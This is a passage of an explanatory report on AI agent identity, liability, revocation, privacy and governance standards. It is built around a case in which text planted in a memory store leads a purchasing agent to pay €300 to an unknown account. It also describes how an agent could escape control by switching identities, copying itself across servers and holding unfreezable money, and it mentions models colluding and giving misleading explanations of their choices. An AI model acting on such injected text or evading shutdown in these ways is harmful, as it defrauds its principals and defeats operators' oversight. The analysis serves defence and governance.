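To find the cause, the software company could rerun the order with and without the memory entry. If the agent picks account 4471 in 19 of 20 runs with the entry and in none without it, the entry is almost certainly the cause. One run of each wouldn't be enough, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. The company also needs the model version, instructions and context from 17 November, but the provider may have retired that version. The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

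Several parties could be liable. The supplier committed fraud if it planted the text, but the supplier may have disappeared. The software company let text from a price list become a rule about payments. The payment provider sent money to an account that the freight company had never used, and the owner's instruction allowed that payment.

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, but the bakery may have a claim under ordinary law. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that principals can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or supervising it badly, and for the agent's own acts if they had enough control over it. Chan and colleagues add that responsibility may be shared between the employee who uses an agent, the manager who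 reviews its actions and the company that employs them. Tracing the payment to one of these parties is therefore useful even if that party isn't fully responsible.

American agencies have begun to define when an agent itself has gone wrong. On 16 October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. They call such an event an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, such as unauthorised financial transactions. The practices treat an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker instructed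 it.

By that definition, the payment to account 4471 probably isn't a control incident, though it might be one if the agent had chosen the account without any hostile text. This distinction helps developers decide what to repair, but it doesn't establish who owes the bakery €300. Developers would need to protect the memory store better in the first case and change the agent in the second.

### How fast a revocation takes effect

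The software company shouldn't wait for the end of the investigation to stop further payments. It may have several things to cancel, and different people have to find out about each:

| What to cancel | Who can cancel it | Who has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | The authorisation server that issued it | Every service that accepts it |
| Agent's key | Whoever controls the DID document or certificate | Everyone who checks the agent's signatures |
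| Owner's permission | The owner | The payment provider and any agent that received part of the authority |
| Credential, such as an importer registration | The issuer | Every company that relies on it |
| Registry listing | The registry | Anyone who has stored the agent's address |

A service can check each token with the issuer before accepting it. This is fast, but it shows the issuer where the agent is active, and the check fails when the issuer is offline. With the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), which Otsuka and colleagues describe, the issuer instead notifies subscribed services as soon as it withdraws access. A service that neither checks nor subscribes will keep accepting the token until it expires.

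Suppose the purchasing agent gets a token at 09:00, a thief copies it at 09:05, and the software company discovers the theft and revokes the agent's access at 09:30. The thief's access then ends at these times:

| | 10-minute token | 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| The thief has only the token, and services wait for it to expire | 09:10 | 09:00 the next day |
| The thief can also get new tokens until the revocation, and services wait for them to expire | 09:40 at the latest | 09:30 the next day at the latest |
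| As above, but services receive a notice 30 seconds after the revocation | 09:30:30 | 09:30:30 |

A thief who has only the copied token can use it for 5 minutes with the shorter lifetime and almost 24 hours with the longer one. The shorter lifetime helps most when nobody notices the theft or a service doesn't receive the notice about it. But an agent that works around the clock needs 144 ten-minute tokens a day, and an authorisation server that goes down for more than ten minutes stops every agent that depends on it.

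DPoP, a standard that requires an agent to sign each request with a private key, prevents a thief from using a stolen token unless they also copy the key. If they do, the company has to replace the matching public key in the agent's DID document. A service that has stored an old copy of the document will keep accepting the stolen key until it fetches the updated version. The thief can also backdate a signature to before the key was revoked, so important signatures need a timestamp from a third party.

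**Sub-agents.** If the purchasing agent has exchanged its token for one that the freight agent can use, cancelling the first token may not affect the second. The rule that delegated authority can't outlast the original authority limits the damage. If tokens last ten minutes, the freight agent must request a new one every ten minutes, and the server can refuse. In a chain of signed credentials, revoking the owner's credential invalidates all the later ones, but only for services that have received notice of the revocation.

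**Tasks under way.** Revoking an agent's access doesn't undo what it has already done. If the freight agent has booked a ship, the booking stands until someone cancels it, and the bank may have already paid out the €300. Cutting off all access at once can also do harm, for example by leaving the vanilla in port with a half-finished customs declaration. It would usually be better to block payments immediately and let the agent finish low-risk work under supervision.

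These decisions may have to be automatic. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The October practices recommend ways to block or terminate agents quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that operators should confirm they have contained the problem before agents resume work.

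### Who can stop an agent that holds its own keys

Supporters of decentralised identity don't want one company to be able to revoke every agent's access. A registry or login provider that all agents depended on could exclude a competitor and see whom the bakery deals with. Otsuka and colleagues add that strict entry rules favour organisations that can afford identity specialists, and those organisations aren't necessarily the most trustworthy. Employees whose agents lack official credentials may also run them outside the company's logs and controls. In a survey Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average.

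Critics worry that nobody may be able to stop an agent that has its own keys, money and copies of its memory. Chaffer and colleagues warn that an agent could escape its liabilities by "whitewashing", or switching to a new identity, while keeping its model, money and skills, much as people use shell companies. They propose a "soulbound" identity, which the agent controls itself but nobody can transfer. They also point to maritime law, which can hold a ship liable when its owners are far away or unknown.

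The comparison with ships is imperfect because a court can hold a ship in port until someone pays, but it can't hold an identifier in the same way. Soulbound identities also don't prevent whitewashing by themselves. Services would have to refuse agents without one, and a central authority, which decentralisation is supposed to avoid, would probably have to limit how many each operator could have.

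Much of the disagreement comes from treating control of an agent as a single thing. Different parties may control its identifier, model, computing, money and access to services:

| | Who can cut it off | Effect on the agent | How the agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Issuer, registry or domain provider; nobody, if the identifier is just a key | It keeps running, but careful partners refuse it | Create a new key |
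| Model | Provider, if the agent rents its model | It can't make decisions | Use a model whose files anyone can download |
| Computing | Cloud company or owner of the machine | It stops | Run a copy elsewhere |
| Money | Bank or payment provider | It can't pay for servers or services | Hold a digital currency that nobody can freeze |
| Access | Each service | It can't act there | Find another service or steal a login |

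Giving an agent its own DID therefore doesn't make it unstoppable. If the freight agent runs on a rented server with a rented model, either the server provider or the model provider can stop it, no matter who controls its keys. Cancelling only its identifier is much less effective, because the agent keeps running.

The hard case is an agent that uses a downloadable model, has copies on servers in several countries and holds money that nobody can freeze. No single company can shut it down. It still has to pay for its servers, so if it has €2,000 and they cost €40 a day, it can run for 50 days without income. Services could deny it income by dealing only with agents that have an accountable operator, but one careless or dishonest service could keep it running. Preventing such copies seems more promising. The October practices single out copied model files and models run without monitoring as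 particular concerns.

The two sides' main demands are mostly compatible. The bakery can have an identifier that no registry can take away, while its partners or the law require a named company to answer for the agent's servers and money. Access is harder to settle, because a shared blocklist would stop a wrongly accused freight company as quickly as a dangerous agent. Several independent lists and a right of appeal would help, but stopping an agent everywhere would then take longer.

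### The privacy cost of traceability

Records that help investigators trace agents can also help others monitor the people who use them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services could link several agents' activities to each other and to the person the agents work for. Agents' requests may also reveal more than web browsing does. In one of her examples, someone asks an agent to find a flight to a job interview that fits their budget, accommodates a medical condition and can be kept from their employer. No company in the transaction needs to know all of this, but one of them might be able to piece it together.

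The bakery could reduce this risk in several ways:

- It could use a different identifier with each company, so that the freight company and a bank can't match their records by name.
- It could use selective disclosure to show that it is a registered importer without revealing its name or registration number. Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.
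- It could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid credential without showing the credential itself. This matters because two companies that see the same signature on a credential can tell that it belongs to the same holder.
- A trusted intermediary could hold its real identity and reveal it only to authorised parties, as Chan and colleagues suggest. They compare this with licence plates, which connect a car to its driver through a registry.

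None of these measures hides the transaction itself. The freight company needs the delivery address, and customs needs the weight, origin and date. Suppose only 12 bakeries import vanilla through a port, and only one of them orders 8 kg in December. Anyone with both the freight and customs records can match that order across them without a name. A rare credential has the same effect, since "registered importer of organic vanilla" might describe only three companies.

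Privacy also makes tracing slower. If the bakery used different identifiers with customs and the freight company, an investigator can't connect the two records without help from the bakery or the intermediary. That delay seems acceptable if the intermediary has to answer lawful requests quickly and record each lookup. But the intermediary would hold a lot of information about many companies, making it an attractive target for thieves and another central point of control.

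### Governance functions the protocols lack

Tracing and revocation deal with agents one at a time. Kang and Diponegoro examined whether five protocols also support groups of agents that make decisions together, such as five agents that have to decide whether a proposed computer system meets a company's compliance rules. They read the specifications as of June 2026 and rated six functions as supported, partial or absent:

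| Function | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting and removing agents, assigning roles | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Deliberation: structured argument and challenge | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent: keeping minority views in the decision record | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
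| Escalation: sending decisions to a person under set conditions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Audit: a tamper-evident log that allows replay of a decision | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

No protocol fully supports any of the six, and 24 of the 30 ratings are "absent". Agents can still send a vote as text in an A2A message, but A2A has no rules for counting votes or rejecting a second vote from the same agent, so each group has to create its own.

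Some ratings are debatable or out of date. MCP got its partial rating for audit partly because of its sessions, which the July revision removed. ACP here is IBM's protocol, which is now part of A2A. A2A's "absent" rating for escalation seems too harsh, because its `AUTH_REQUIRED` state can pause a task until a person approves it. A2A doesn't define when an agent must ask, so it doesn't meet the full definition, but Kang and Diponegoro's criteria allow a partial rating in such cases.

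They conclude that governance needs a new layer above the current protocols. They want its basic messages standardised so that companies can share tools and audit formats. The test for where each function belongs is whether agents from different companies need to understand a message in the same way, and whether the rule behind it should be the same for everyone.

By this test, an audit record belongs partly in the protocol. An investigator has to join logs from the bakery, the freight company and customs, so all three logs need common fields for the task, the time and the event that led to each action. A request for human approval also needs common fields, but the conditions that trigger it should stay outside the protocol, because a bakery might want to approve every payment over €500 and a bank only those over €50,000.

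Voting, deliberation and dissent belong in the applications built on the protocol rather than in the protocol itself. The purchasing agent and the freight agent are customer and contractor, so they have nothing to vote on. Groups that do vote will want different rules, and a standard voting message wouldn't prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities to get extra votes. It would be useful for the protocol to define a common format for signed membership credentials, but each group should decide whom to admit.

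A2A's extensions could carry the shared parts without changing the core protocol. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed a governance extension by June, which may reflect neglect or low demand. Governance can also work without protocol support. Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which public "governance graphs" reduced collusion between language models from 50% to 5.6%.

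### Who sets the rules

Most of the current rules for connected agents are voluntary standards, guidance or plans:

| Body | Measure | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP and A2A | Published; voluntary |
| W3C | DIDs and verifiable credentials | Published standards; voluntary |
| W3C | Strategy paper on AI agents | Discussion paper |
| IETF | OAuth | Published standard; voluntary |
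| IETF | Web Bot Auth and agent proposals for OAuth | In development or under discussion |
| NIST | Ten tenets for agent identity; incident practices | Voluntary guidance |
| NIST | Practice guide with example systems | Planned |
| China | National standard on agent interconnection | Announced; legal force unclear |
| Estonia | Digital identities for AI agents | Plan |
| American Arbitration Association | Legal Context Protocol | Launched; voluntary |
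| International Telecommunication Union | Focus group on trust and identity | Early discussion |

**Internet standards bodies.** A company may ignore MCP, A2A, or W3C and IETF standards, but it has to follow them if it wants its software to work with others' software that uses them. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, Le Hegaret (2026) asks W3C members how web standards should handle consent, privacy and liability when agents act for people. He cites one security company's figures showing that only 2.3% of agents' website visits in June 2026 were to checkout and payment pages, so there may still be time to set rules before agents routinely make payments.

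In November, an IETF session called AUDIT discussed how to trace delegation and interactions between agents. The OAuth group is considering several proposals for agents, but *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) stresses that discussing a proposal there doesn't make it a standard. Another group is developing Web Bot Auth, a way for automated programs to prove their identity to websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). It has the most downloads of the agent identity projects, according to *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards, who runs two companies in this field, notes that it identifies the agent making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what it may do.

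NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). More than 600 responses to a related paper on agent identity helped shape the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions are recorded in a log that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence regulators' expectations and procurement standards, so a freight company that wants government contracts may have to follow them.

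**China and Estonia.** Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes China's standard as the country's first on connecting AI agents. The standard has seven parts and is meant to include a single framework for managing agents' identities. The article doesn't specify whether companies must follow it, and China issues both mandatory and recommended national standards. If this one is mandatory, the bakery's agent might need a recognised identity to deal with a Chinese supplier. The article only briefly mentions Estonia's plan to give agents digital identities, so it is too early to tell who would be liable for an agent that has one.

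Existing laws on contracts, fraud, payments and data protection still apply to the people and companies behind the agents. Laws written for AI add little to these so far. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority.

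Companies can settle some of these questions by contract. The **Legal Context Protocol** lets a company publish its terms, the governing law and the dispute procedure in a form that agents can find and verify. Google and IBM are among its supporters, and any organisation with a web server can use it. The American Arbitration Association resolves commercial disputes, so it could gain business if the protocol spreads. If the bakery and the freight company had agreed terms in advance, they would know where to take a dispute about a late shipment. The protocol wouldn't help the bakery recover its €300 from the owner of account 4471, who never agreed to any terms.
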